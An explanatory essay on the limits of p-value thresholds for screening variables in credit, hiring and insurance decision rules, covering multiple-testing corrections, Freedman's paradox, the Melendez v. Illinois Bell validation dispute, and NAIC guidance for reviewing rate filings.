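# Do statistical significance thresholds protect against spurious AI decision rules?

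## What a significance threshold tests, and what happens when there are thousands of variables

A decision rule is a procedure, such as a fitted model with a cut-off, that uses data about a person or case to make a decision, like whether to grant a loan or what premium to charge. Its inputs are called features or variables. Developers mostly find them by gathering a large pool of candidates, comparing each with the outcome they want to predict, and keeping those that seem to correlate with it. In any sample, some variables will correlate with the outcome by chance, so developers usually screen them with a test of statistical significance. Some regulators expect a company's filing, the documents it submits to justify the rule, to show a significant result for each variable.

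Suppose a lender files a rule that uses 40 features to predict which borrowers will default, each with a p-value below 0.05. The filing does not mention that the lender's software tried 5,000 candidate variables to find these 40. How much should the 40 p-values reassure a reviewer?

### What a p-value measures

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the sample if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions held. Here, the null hypothesis is that the feature has no relationship to default. Suppose weekend applicants defaulted at a different rate from weekday applicants, with a p-value of 0.03. If the two groups carried the same risk, about 3 samples in 100 would still show a gap at least that large. A significance threshold is the p-value below which analysts call a relationship statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.05, which is common, a variable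 with no relationship to the outcome has a 5% chance of passing.

People often read the p-value backwards, as the probability that the relationship is a fluke. Marco Folpmers, a risk-management partner at Deloitte in the Netherlands, does this in an otherwise careful article on credit-risk modeling, where he writes that p-values "indicate the likelihood that observed dependencies are due to chance". That is a different quantity. Mao, in *Significance Testing, P Hacking, and Publication Bias*, uses Bayes' theorem to separate the two:

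Pr(no relationship | data) = Pr(data | no relationship) × Pr(no relationship) / Pr(data)

The p-value corresponds only loosely to the first factor on the right, because it also covers data more extreme than those observed. Calculating the left-hand side also requires Pr(no relationship), which is roughly the share of noise among the candidates before any testing, and no significance test provides it.

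The p-value also does not measure the size of a relationship. In a file of a million loans, a correlation of 0.003 between a feature and default has a p-value of about 0.003, though the feature accounts for less than a thousandth of one percent of the variation in outcomes. In small groups, a gap that matters to a bank may fail to reach significance. Folpmers gives the example of a rating bucket with a predicted default rate of 5% and an observed rate of 10%.

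Statistical significance also doesn't establish causation. In *From Association to Causation via Regression*, the statistician David Freedman (1997) reviewed nearly a century of attempts by social scientists to deduce causes from regression models and judged that they had not succeeded. A lender may not care about causes, since a feature can predict default without causing it. But the lender will care whether the relationship lasts, and a p-value computed on past loans doesn't show whether next year's borrowers will resemble last year's.

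### The arithmetic of 5,000 candidates

Suppose that 50 of the lender's 5,000 candidates have a real relationship to default and the other 4,950 are noise. Suppose also that the test has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real relationship four times out of five at the 0.05 threshold. Then:

- noise variables that pass: 4,950 × 0.05 = 247.5
- real variables that pass: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- noise as a share of all that pass: 247.5 / 287.5 = 86%

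The economist Lang remarks, in a paper drawn from his presidential address to the Society of Labor Economists, that most people with conventional statistical training, if they don't stop to think, will answer "5 percent" when asked how often a result that is significant at the 5% level is false. At 80% power, that answer is about right when a little over half of the candidate variables are real. If only 500 of the 5,000 are real, 36% of the significant results are false, and if only 50 are real, 86% are false. The threshold is the same in each case. Only the share of real variables changes, and it tends to fall as a developer adds whatever data are cheap to collect.

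The lender would probably not pick its 40 features at random from the 288 or so that pass. If it took the 40 with the smallest p-values, about 23 would reflect real relationships and 17 would be noise, assuming that the real relationships are all equally strong. All 40 would have p-values below 0.004, so a reviewer looking for suspicious results clustered just under 0.05 would find none. Even in a pool of 5,000 variables that were all noise, the 40 smallest p-values would typically be 0.008 or less.

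When someone runs many tests, some can pass by luck. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem and measure it in two main ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. For n independent tests of true null hypotheses at threshold α, it equals 1 − (1 − α)^n. Folpmers applies this to credit models and gets 9.75% for two tests at the 5% level and more than 25% for six. At the same level, the rate is 64% for 20 tests and almost exactly 100% for 5,000. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It is 86% in the lender's uncorrected search described above.

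### Two corrections and what they cost

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate, which is the chance that at least one noise variable passes. The analyst divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 5,000 candidates at 0.05 give a cut-off of 0.05/5,000 = 0.00001. The expected number of noise variables that pass falls from 247.5 to about 0.05, and the family-wise error rate is under 5%. Both results hold whether or not the candidates are correlated.

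The stricter threshold reduces the test's power. If the test statistic follows a normal curve, a test with 80% power at 0.05 has only about 5% power at 0.00001. The lender would find only two or three of its 50 real variables. To get back to 80% power, it would need about three and a half times as many loan records.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder procedure in 1995, which controls the false discovery rate. The analyst picks a tolerable rate q, say 5%, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The p-value at rank i gets its own limit, q × i/m. The analyst then finds the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its limit, and declares that result and everything ranked above it in the list significant. For ten p-values and q = 0.05 it goes like this:

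| Rank | p-value | Limit (0.05 × rank/10) | At or below its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.050 | no |

The procedure accepts every rank up to the last one that meets its limit. Here that is rank 4, so it accepts ranks 1 to 4, including rank 3, which misses its own limit. A plain 0.05 threshold would have accepted seven of the ten, and Bonferroni, with a cut-off of 0.005, would have accepted two.

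Applied to the lender's pool, the options compare as follows. The figures are expected values and assume, as before, 50 equally strong real variables.

| Rule | Effective p-value cut-off | Noise variables that pass | Real variables that pass | Real variables missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 248 | 40 | 10 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 20% | about 0.0007 | 3.4 | 14 | 36 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 5% | about 0.00006 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 44 |
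| Bonferroni | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 47 |

Geneticists faced this choice early because they routinely test thousands of genes at once. Fan, Han and Liu (2014) write in *Challenges of Big Data analysis* that controlling the probability of even one false discovery no longer suits work on that scale, and that procedures for controlling the false discovery rate have replaced it. The drawback for a regulator is that this weaker guarantee covers the average share of false positives in a list, not any particular variable on it, while a rule about "each variable" seems to require assurance about each one. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a certain way, and lenders' variables (income, rent, postcode and so on) may or may not meet that condition.

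### Freedman's paradox

So far each variable has had one test on its own. Developers usually fit a model with many variables, drop the weak ones and fit again. David Freedman tested this procedure on pure noise in 1983, as described in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2010). He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as explanatory variables. He fitted a regression on all 50, kept the variables that passed a loose screen at p < 0.25, and fitted a second regression on those variables, using the same 100 rows.

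R-squared is the share of the outcome's variation that such a model accounts for in the sample. The F-test assesses the model as a whole, giving a p-value for the hypothesis that every coefficient is zero, which is true in this experiment.

The teaching notebook OSE Data Science's *Regression estimators of causal effects* contains the complete output of one run of this experiment:

| | All 50 noise variables | The survivors, refitted |
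|---|---|---|
| Variables in the model | 50 | 19 |
| R-squared | 0.545 | 0.402 |
| Adjusted R-squared | 0.081 | 0.260 |
| F-statistic | 1.18 | 2.83 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.286 | 0.0006 |
| Variables with p < 0.05 | 3 | 6 |

A single run could be a fluke. Freedman ran his experiment only ten times, according to Alexej (2017), who repeated it 1,000 times for the blog post *Freedman's paradox*. On average, R-squared fell from 0.50 in the full model to 0.31 in the refit, while the F-statistic rose from 1.05 to 3.28 and its p-value fell from 0.50 to 0.011. So the typical refit passes an overall test at the 5% level even though the data are pure noise.

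The F-test for the full model is not misleading, because it adjusts for the number of columns. With 100 rows, each noise column accounts for about one hundredth of the variation, so 50 of them give an R-squared of about 0.5, which looks impressive only if one ignores the number of columns.

The refit is misleading because the screen used the outcome to select the variables. With exactly uncorrelated columns, the quarter of noise variables that survive a 25% screen account for about 72% of the total fit, because the screen keeps those that fit best. All the noise variables together fit half of the variation, so the 12 or 13 survivors fit about 36% of it. (Simulated averages are a little lower because random columns are never exactly uncorrelated.) The second F-test adjusts for the number of surviving columns as if they had been picked without looking at the outcome, and ignores the 37 or 38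 that the screen discarded.

The same thing happens to the individual variables. In the OSE Data Science run, column X24 had a p-value of 0.175 in the full model and 0.008 in the refit, on the same data. Part of this drop comes from a lower estimate of the background noise. The 31 discarded columns explained the least, so dropping them added 31 degrees of freedom to the error estimate but little unexplained variation, and the estimated noise variance fell by about a fifth. Even adjusted R-squared, which analysts use because it penalizes extra variables, more than tripled.

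In this run, applying a Bonferroni correction to the refit would not repair it. The column X22, which contains only random numbers, had a p-value of 0.003 in the full model. A correction at that stage would have rejected it, because the cut-off for 50 variables is 0.05/50 = 0.001. In the refit, its p-value is below 0.0005, so it passes the cut-off for 19 variables and even the stricter one for all 50.

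In *Valid F-screening in linear regression*, McGough, Witten and Kessler (2025) explain the general point using a simpler practice they call F-screening, in which the analyst runs the overall F-test first and examines individual coefficients only if it is significant. In a model with a single noise variable, the overall test and the variable's own test are identical. If the analyst reports the variable's test only when the overall test is significant at the same threshold, every reported result is a false positive. They argue that a multiple-testing correction accounts for the number of tests, but not for the fact that the analyst would not have tested the coefficients if the overall test had not been significant.

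The proposed remedy is a selective p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme given that the model passed the screen. It needs only the standard regression output, so someone reviewing a filing could compute it without the raw data. But it applies only if the analyst fixed the coefficient of interest beforehand and the screen was the overall F-test. Conditioning on a search through 5,000 candidates is much more complicated.

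The order of steps also matters when checking the model on rows it has not seen. Only holdout data, which the developer keeps out of every step of model building, including the choice of variables, give a reliable check. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the error a regression would make on a row left out of the fit as the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h is a number called the row's leverage. The average leverage equals the number of coefficients divided by the number of rows. For the full noise model that is 51/100, so errors on left-out rows are about twice the fitted ones, and the check correctly shows that the model predicts far worse than the plain average of the outcome would. For the refit the average leverage is 20/100. By the same rough calculation, the squared errors come to about 93% of the outcome's variation, so the model appears to have slight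 predictive power. It actually has none, and the check misses this because the left-out row had already been used in the screening.

Only part of this problem depends on Freedman's crowded setting, with one variable for every two rows. *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression* (Freedman, Pee and Midthune, 1992; L. S. Freedman is a different person) finds that the underestimated noise becomes a practical concern once the number of variables exceeds a quarter of the number of observations. The problem is more serious for logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes such as default. A lender with 5,000 candidate variables would need at least 20,000 loans to stay within that limit, which large lenders have. However, more records don't reduce the number of noise variables that pass a 0.05 threshold by luck. About 248, or 5% of the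 noise variables, would pass whether the lender had 20,000 loans or 20 million.

Selection also distorts the estimated size of real effects. Lukacs and colleagues simulated 40 observations of an outcome with one weak real influence, a coefficient of 0.05, and seven noise variables, then ran stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables by p-value. When the procedure kept the real variable, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. With so little data, a weak variable passes only in samples that exaggerate its effect. In a companion simulation with 20 noise variables and an entry threshold of 0.15, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 41.9% of the time. At a threshold of 0.05, they note, none of the intervals would have contained the true value, because a noise variable would enter only when its interval excluded it.

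They recommend averaging over many candidate models instead of choosing a single best one, which brought coverage back to about 95% in the noise experiment. The averaged estimate of the weak coefficient was 0.031, so it erred in the other direction, but by much less. Averaging over every combination of 20 variables took 1,048,576 regressions per data set. In real work, they advise analysts to use prior knowledge to keep the list of models short rather than try every possible one. Freedman wrote that when there are many unrelated variables and no clear specification in advance, uncritical use of standard methods leads to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

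### How strong a chance relationship can get

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, study how strong chance findings can look. Suppose that none of the p variables in a pool is related to the outcome. Their maximum spurious correlation is the highest correlation that any weighted combination of s of those variables has with the outcome in a sample of n observations. It depends on n, s and p, and somewhat on how the variables correlate with each other.

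With 100 records and s = 1, the single best of 50 independent noise variables typically has a correlation of about 0.25 with the outcome. The figure is about 0.33 with 1,000 variables and about 0.37 with 5,000, so a hundred times as many candidates raise the best chance correlation by half. The correlation grows much faster with s, the number of variables combined. For independent variables, Fan and colleagues prove that n times the squared maximum correlation behaves, in large samples, like the sum of the s largest values when p draws from a standard normal distribution are squared. With 10,000 loans and 5,000 noise variables, the best single variable has a correlation of roughly 0.04 with the outcome, and the best 40 together have roughly 0.19. Real predictors in credit scoring are often weak, so a correlation of 0.19 is high enough to look like a discovery.

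The problem is worse with small samples. The same paper uses gene-expression data from 90 people to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. The lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, picks 25 of them, and a refit on those 25 has a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. Intuition about what counts as a high correlation doesn't help in judging whether this beats the best 25-variable fit available by chance from a pool of that size.

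*Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (Fan and Zhou, 2015) makes such a comparison for yes-or-no outcomes. It uses 10,707 genes to predict whether each of 246 patients in German neuroblastoma trials would survive three years without a relapse or similar event.

Ten-fold cross-validation, a widely used way to choose a model's size, splits the data into ten parts and predicts each part from the other nine. When it was used to decide how many genes the lasso should keep, it chose 40. Those 40 genes did not fit the data significantly better than the best 40 noise variables would. The largest model on the lasso's path that did beat chance had 17 genes, less than half as many.

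### Forking paths

Everything above assumes that someone can count the tests. Often nobody can, because the search includes analyses the developer would have run had the data looked different. A lender's analyst has to decide whether default means 60 days late or 90, whether to drop the loans from a bad quarter, and whether to use income or its logarithm. Even if she looks at the data, makes each choice sensibly, and runs a single test, its p-value is misleading if other data would have led her to other choices, because the calculation assumes she would have run the same test whatever the sample showed. Analysis choices that depend on the data are called forking paths, and they can arise without any intent to mislead. The University of Texas' *Appendix for Day 4*, a set of course notes, discusses "hidden comparisons" and advises researchers to settle their questions before they gather data.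 Indiana University's lecture notes *Data snooping (part I)* describe a search of more than 20,000 regressions, in which chance alone would produce a p-value near 1/20,000. They point out that the real search was larger, because general knowledge had guided the choice of regressions, and that knowledge came partly from regressions other people had run earlier. Studies of many analysts working on the same data have examined how much difference defensible choices make in practice.

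### Three things a threshold might be asked to stop

A regulator who requires significance could worry about chance findings, real associations that do not carry over to new cases, or gaming. The lender's rule could have any of these problems, and a p-value is relevant to each in a very different way.

Significance tests exist to guard against chance findings, such as a higher default rate among weekend applicants that was an accident of the sample. A threshold that accounts for the full number of candidate variables keeps most such variables out, though it also misses some real effects, as described above. Fresh data from the same population will expose most of the rest of the chance findings.

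A real association that does not carry over to other loans is harder to detect. Suppose the lender's records come from two years in which a large factory closed, and living in the factory's postcode strongly predicted default. Any other sample from those borrowers and years would show the same association, and more records would push its p-value closer to zero, so a stricter threshold does not help. Yet the association may be worthless for loans made after the town recovers, or in another state. Folpmers calls for testing every credit model on a separate sample and also out of time, on the most recent borrowers, whom the developer leaves out of the model building. The out-of-time test might detect that the association has weakened, provided the town has begun to recover by then.

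Gaming means producing or destroying an association on purpose. Applicants may learn that applying at two in the morning counts against them and apply later in the day instead. The old p-value correctly described borrowers who had no reason to hide the hour, but the lender's use of the rule made it obsolete. Developers can game the approval by running tests until enough variables pass and reporting only those. These are chance findings, so a correction for multiple tests works against them, but only if the regulator learns how many candidates there were. A lender that runs 5,000 tests but reports only 40 faces a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00125 instead of 0.00001, and about six of its 4,950 noise variables would pass.

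## Hiring tests: the 0.05 rule in the 1978 US guidelines

Since 1978, US regulators have applied a rule to hiring tests much like the one the lender faces. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) sometimes require an employer to prove that a test relates to job performance, and a correlation significant at the 0.05 level is generally enough proof. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, adopted the guidelines jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice.

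### When an employer has to validate a test

Many tests never need this evidence, because an employer has to validate a test only if it has an adverse impact, meaning that members of some race, sex or ethnic group pass at a substantially lower rate. As a rule of thumb, the agencies generally find adverse impact when a group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass, the second rate is 75% of the first, which is below four-fifths.

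The employer can then offer any of three kinds of study. A content study compares the test with the work itself, as when a typist takes a typing test. A construct study checks whether the test measures a trait that matters for the job. A criterion-related study uses data on employees to show that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, "important elements of job performance". The 0.05 threshold, in section 14(B)(5), applies to criterion-related studies. With any of the three, the employer should also look for other tests that are about as valid and have less adverse impact.

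The agencies knew that a low p-value could mislead, and they added two cautions. One, in section 14(B)(6), covers tests that have a significant but low correlation in a study of many people. Reliance on such a test "will be subject to close review if it has a large adverse impact". However, the guidelines set no minimum correlation.

Section 14(B)(7) covers what the agencies call capitalization on chance. This can happen when an employer studies many tests, or many measures of job performance, and relies on the few that came out well, or when it calculates the best weights for several tests in one sample and reports the validity from that same sample. The section lists two safeguards, a large sample and cross-validation, which here means checking the result on other people. It includes no correction for the number of tests.

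As with the lender's loans, a larger sample doesn't reduce the share of noise variables that pass the 0.05 threshold. It does shrink the correlations of those that pass, so it protects against spurious rules only if reviewers check the size of the correlation as well as the p-value.

### *Melendez v. Illinois Bell*

In 1988 Carmelo Melendez applied to the Illinois Bell Telephone Company for a job as assistant manager of urban affairs, which involved working with the local Latino community. He did well in the leadership interview but failed the Basic Scholastic Aptitude Test (BSAT), a timed test of verbal and quantitative ability that AT&T had developed. He sued, and in 1994 a federal trial court ruled that the BSAT was invalid and discriminatory for hiring Latinos. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals affirmed the judgment in 1996.

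Bryant and Siegel (2010) go through the statistics of the case in *Junk Science, Test Validity, and the Uniform Guidelines for Personnel Selection Procedures*. They were Melendez's expert witness and lawyer, respectively, so they give the winning side's account, but most of the correlations they reprint come from AT&T's own validation report.

In 1987–88, 87% of white applicants passed the BSAT, compared with 57% of Black applicants and 53% of Latino applicants. Because of this adverse impact, Illinois Bell needed evidence that the test was valid, and it relied on two studies by AT&T's psychologists.

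The Preliminary Study covered 229 managers at eight locations who had taken a large battery of tests. A year after hiring, supervisors rated them on 13 measures, such as planning, leadership and overall performance. The psychologists built the BSAT from the verbal and math questions that correlated with these ratings. They then correlated BSAT scores with the ratings, apparently for the same managers. In the Followup Study, 286 applicants at 11 locations took the finished test, and supervisors rated them a year later on 15 measures.

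| Study and group | People | Ratings significantly correlated with the BSAT | Correlation with overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, everyone | 153 | 12 of 13 | 0.38 |
| Preliminary, white | 94 | 4 of 13 | 0.13 |
| Preliminary, Black | 39 | 7 of 13 | 0.46 |
| Followup, everyone | 286 | 13 of 15 | 0.21 |
| Followup, white | 147 | 4 of 15 | 0.14 |
| Followup, Black | 76 | 8 of 15 | 0.26 |
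| Followup, Latino | 57 | 1 of 15 | 0.14 |

(The Preliminary correlations cover only 153 of the 229 managers. Sixteen of those were Hispanic, too few for the report to give them a column.)

The BSAT was valid by the 0.05 rule when everyone was analyzed together. Its correlation with overall performance had a p-value below 0.00001 in the first study and below 0.001 in the second. According to Bryant and Siegel, Illinois Bell based its case largely on the 0.38 correlation.

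That number was almost certain to be too high, because the psychologists had chosen the questions for their fit with the ratings, much as Freedman's screening step selected random columns. On new people the correlation fell to 0.21, and the share of variation in the ratings that the test accounted for fell from 14% to 4%. Some of the drop may have occurred because applicants in the Followup Study mostly had to pass the BSAT to get the job. If so, their scores covered a narrower range, which lowers a correlation. Either way, cross-validation showed a much weaker relationship than the first p-value suggested.

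### Mixing groups

Another part of the 0.38 came from combining groups with different averages. In the Preliminary Study, Black managers scored lower than white managers on the BSAT and received lower ratings. Gaps like these produce a correlation in the combined data even if scores and ratings are unrelated within each group. Bryant and Siegel illustrate this with invented data on shoe size and salary for ten women and ten men. The correlation is 0.07 among the women and 0.05 among the men, but 0.78 for all twenty, with p < 0.001.

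In the Preliminary Study, the combined correlation was higher than both the white and the Black correlation on six of the 13 ratings. For overall performance, the average of the two groups' correlations, weighted by group size, is about 0.23, compared with a combined correlation of 0.38. A stricter significance threshold would not have helped, because the same gap would appear in any sample from the same workforce.

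To the extent that the combined correlation comes from the gap between groups, the score is a stand-in for race. This is true even if an employer argues that the combined correlation is the relevant one because it hires from a mixed pool of applicants. Bryant and Siegel point out that the gap in ratings may also reflect biased supervisors. They recommend standardizing scores and ratings within each group before combining the data, provided that the relationship between them is similar across groups. In the shoe-size example, this lowers the combined correlation to 0.06.

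### Counting the tests

Bryant and Siegel's tables contain 99 correlations, though they count 109. AT&T's full report contained roughly 1,100 tests by their estimate, all at the 0.05 level. If no relationship were real, about 55 of those tests would pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests gives a cut-off of about 0.000045.

Seven of the 99 printed correlations pass this cut-off in two-sided tests. All seven come from the combined groups, where differences between the groups' averages inflate them. No correlation within the white, Black or Latino groups passes, although one comes close (0.44, between BSAT scores and written communication among Black employees in the Followup Study).

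But the correction is too severe to settle whether the BSAT worked. With 57 people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 to pass, and only one of the 99 is that strong. Bryant and Siegel did not use the correction in court and describe their approach there as a middle ground. They print the criterion they used as 0.05, but they probably meant 0.01, which they propose elsewhere as a minimum. They also write that no correlation in the Followup Study met the criterion. At 0.01, that is true for white and Latino employees but not for Black employees or for all employees together.

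The Latino results were the hardest to interpret. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant, and only in a one-sided test. However, an expert for Illinois Bell pointed out that 14 were positive. He argued that if the true correlations were zero, positive and negative signs should be equally likely, and the probability of 14 or more positives out of 15 would be about 0.0005.

Bryant and Siegel reply that results in the right direction aren't enough. Their own reanalysis offers a better answer. They found that the 15 ratings were so closely related that they amounted to a single measure of performance. The 15 signs were therefore not independent, and chance in a single sample could make nearly all of them positive.

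The same finding weakens Bryant and Siegel's case, because 15 near-identical ratings can't count as 15 separate failures either. The one correlation that matters is then the 0.14 with overall performance, which has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.39. Bryant and Siegel conclude that the BSAT predicted Latinos' performance no better than chance. The data are compatible with that, but also with a correlation as high as the 0.26 among Black employees.

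Illinois Bell's lawyers also tried to use the number of ratings in the company's defense. Under the guidelines, a test is unfair if one group scores lower on it and the difference does not appear in "a measure of job performance". White employees had significantly higher ratings than Latinos on three of the 15 measures, and a defense lawyer suggested in questions at trial that this was enough to make the test fair. The judge struck the questions. Under that reading, an employer could defend almost any test by having supervisors rate more skills until one showed a gap.

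The courts never had to choose between the two experts. Illinois Bell had abused the process for exchanging evidence before trial, so Melendez was able to bar its expert's testimony. In the passages that Bryant and Siegel quote, the Seventh Circuit cites "strong evidence of the BSAT's inability to predict job performance" and accepts the trial court's finding that business needs did not justify the test's discriminatory effect. Those passages do not mention the number of comparisons. On that evidence, the case is a weak precedent for requiring employers to correct for multiple testing.

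### Statistical and practical significance

In the Followup Study, which included 147 white employees and 57 Latinos, the correlation between BSAT scores and overall performance was 0.14 in each group. AT&T's report marks the correlation as significant only for white employees, because their sample was larger.

The test statistic for a correlation r in a sample of n people is r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²). For small correlations this is close to r√n, and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level requires it to reach about 1.96. The smallest correlation that passes is therefore about 1.96/√n. (The BSAT tables seem to use one-sided tests in places, for which the figure is about 1.64/√n.)

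The last column of the next table gives the share of people with above-average test scores who also perform above average on the job, assuming that scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution. Choosing people at random would give 50%.

| People in the study | Smallest significant correlation | Variation accounted for | Above-average scorers who perform above average |
|---|---|---|---|
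| 57 | 0.26 | 6.7% | 58% |
| 286 | 0.12 | 1.3% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04% | 50.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.0004% | 50.06% |

With a million records, a test that is barely better than chance can satisfy section 14(B)(5). In data about people, most variables are probably at least weakly correlated with most others, so at that scale the threshold excludes very few tests. In a small study, it often excludes tests that do have predictive value. A test with a true correlation of 0.2 would reach significance in only about a third of studies with 57 people.

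In a large sample, even a low correlation can be statistically significant. Section 14(B)(6) of the guidelines addresses this by requiring close review of hiring tests that rely on such correlations, but only if the tests have a large adverse impact. The agencies gave no figure for a low correlation, so the outcome depends on the reviewer.

### Models built from correlations

The guidelines were written for tests that someone designs first and then compares with job performance. Software builds a data-mined hiring model, like the lender's rule, from whatever correlates with the outcome in past records, so the comparison comes before the design.

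Under Title VII, once a plaintiff shows that a hiring practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Data-mined models are built to predict outcomes that employers care about, and *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, argues that a model will usually pass this test if the outcome it predicts is relevant to the job. The plaintiff then has to show that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well with less disparate impact, which is hard to do from outside the company.

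Pauline Kim, in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), argues that asking whether such a model correlates with job performance is nearly tautological, because the software chose the variables for that correlation. She would put more of the burden on employers by having them show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that errors or bias in the underlying data do not explain its results.

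Employers can fairly reply that criterion-related studies have never required an explanation of why a test predicts performance. Requiring every variable to make sense to a judge could exclude useful predictors and admit useless ones that have a plausible explanation.

Section 14(B)(7) also makes an automatic pass less likely than the argument suggests. An employer that reports the correlation from the data it searched does what the section cautions against. On holdout data, a model built entirely from noise has only about a 5% chance of passing a two-sided test at 0.05, so cross-validation screens out most chance findings. It does much less to screen out weak but real correlations, because with 100,000 holdout records even a correlation of 0.01 is significant.

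### Where the guidelines stand

The federal government spent much of 2026 dismantling the guidelines. On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that they were unconstitutional. The office reasoned that the guidelines create liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers toward race-based decisions, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). It also called aptitude tests "presumptively job-related" and wrote that an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Under that standard, Illinois Bell would have had little need for a validation study.

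The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), which took effect on October 26, removed the Labor Department's copy of the guidelines.

The EEOC has moved more slowly. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal to rescind "decades-old guidelines" on hiring, almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding the guidelines' interpretive parts, including the validation standards, with effect from January 2027. A separate proposal would end the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December.

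Withdrawing the guidelines would not change Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include the disparate-impact standard. Applicants could still sue, and employers would still have to show that a test with a disparate impact is job-related. As National Law Review notes, courts might keep treating the guidelines' validation principles as persuasive. They could also accept weaker evidence than a significant correlation, or demand stronger evidence.

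## Insurance rate filings: p-values checked by state regulators

US insurers price car and home policies with decision rules much like the lender's, and they usually have to justify those rules sooner than employers, who may never have to defend a hiring test unless someone challenges it. Insurers generally send their rates and supporting evidence to the insurance department of each state where they sell policies. Some states must approve the rates before insurers can charge them, others let insurers file around the time the rates take effect, and some require no filing.

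State laws typically prohibit insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. According to minutes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), Pennsylvania regulator Michael McKenney told colleagues that charging two customers with the same risk profile different rates for the same coverage is unfair discrimination. A spurious variable can cause this by splitting people of equal risk into groups that pay different prices.

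### The model in the filing

The NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) is a white paper that helps state regulators review these filings. It reports that most of the predictive models behind personal car and home insurance rates are generalized linear models, or GLMs. A GLM has three parts:

- a target variable Y, such as the number of claims or the cost per claim, which follows a distribution that the modeler chooses
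- a linear predictor, η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ, which adds up the variables, each multiplied by a coefficient
- a link function g, which connects the two through g(E(Y)) = η, where E(Y) is the expected value of the target

Insurers often use a logarithm as the link. Adding terms on the log scale means multiplying on the ordinary scale, so each coefficient, once exponentiated, becomes a multiplier on the premium, called a relativity. If the coefficient for parking on the street is 0.10, the relativity is e^0.10, or about 1.105, and people who park on the street pay about 10.5% more than otherwise identical customers. If that coefficient has a standard error of 0.04, it lies 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.012.

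The p-value applies to the model's estimate, but an insurer may file a different relativity. The NAIC therefore advises reviewers to compare the two and ask for the reasons for any significant difference.

### What reviewers ask for, and in what order

The NAIC is a nonprofit association of state insurance regulators and has no power to approve or reject rates. Its white paper lists 79 pieces of information a reviewer might want about a GLM and ranks them by importance. Reviewers need Level 1 information to begin a review and Level 2 information to continue it, except for the most basic models. They typically request Level 3 information only if the first two levels leave concerns unresolved, and Level 4 only if they have serious concerns that the rates may be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. States can request any item earlier, and none is mandatory for every filing.

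These items bear most directly on spurious variables:

| Item | Information | Level |
|---|---|---|
| B.4.b | Significance tests for every variable, and which data the insurer used for them | 1 |
| B.4.c | The significance threshold, the reason for it, and a justification for anything kept that misses it | 1 |
| B.1.g | How the insurer selected its variables | 1 |
| B.1.c | How it divided its data, and whether it looked at the validation data early | 1 |
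| B.4.g | How it tested the model's stability over time | 2 |
| B.3.d | A rational explanation for the effect of each variable | 3 |
| B.3.b | The variables it considered but did not use, and why | 4 |

The p-value standard for rate filings is looser than the one for hiring tests. The NAIC tells reviewers that p-values above 5% "are large and should be questioned", but adds that reasonable business judgment can sometimes justify them. It also says a lower threshold may be appropriate when the insurer evaluated many candidate variables, but gives no formula.

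Exceptions to a significance threshold are sometimes justified. Insurers often divide a variable into levels, such as age bands, and test each level against a base level. Suppose drivers aged 30 to 34 and 40 to 44 differ significantly from the base group, while those aged 35 to 39 have a similar coefficient but a p-value of 0.08 because the insurer covers fewer of them. Dropping the middle band would give these drivers the base rate only because the insurer has less data on them.

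A variable with more levels also has more chances of a false positive. A variable with 30 levels involves 29 comparisons with the base level. If the variable were noise and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at 5% would be 77%. The actual figure is somewhat lower because the comparisons share a base level. A single test of the whole variable avoids this problem, but the NAIC puts that test at Level 2.

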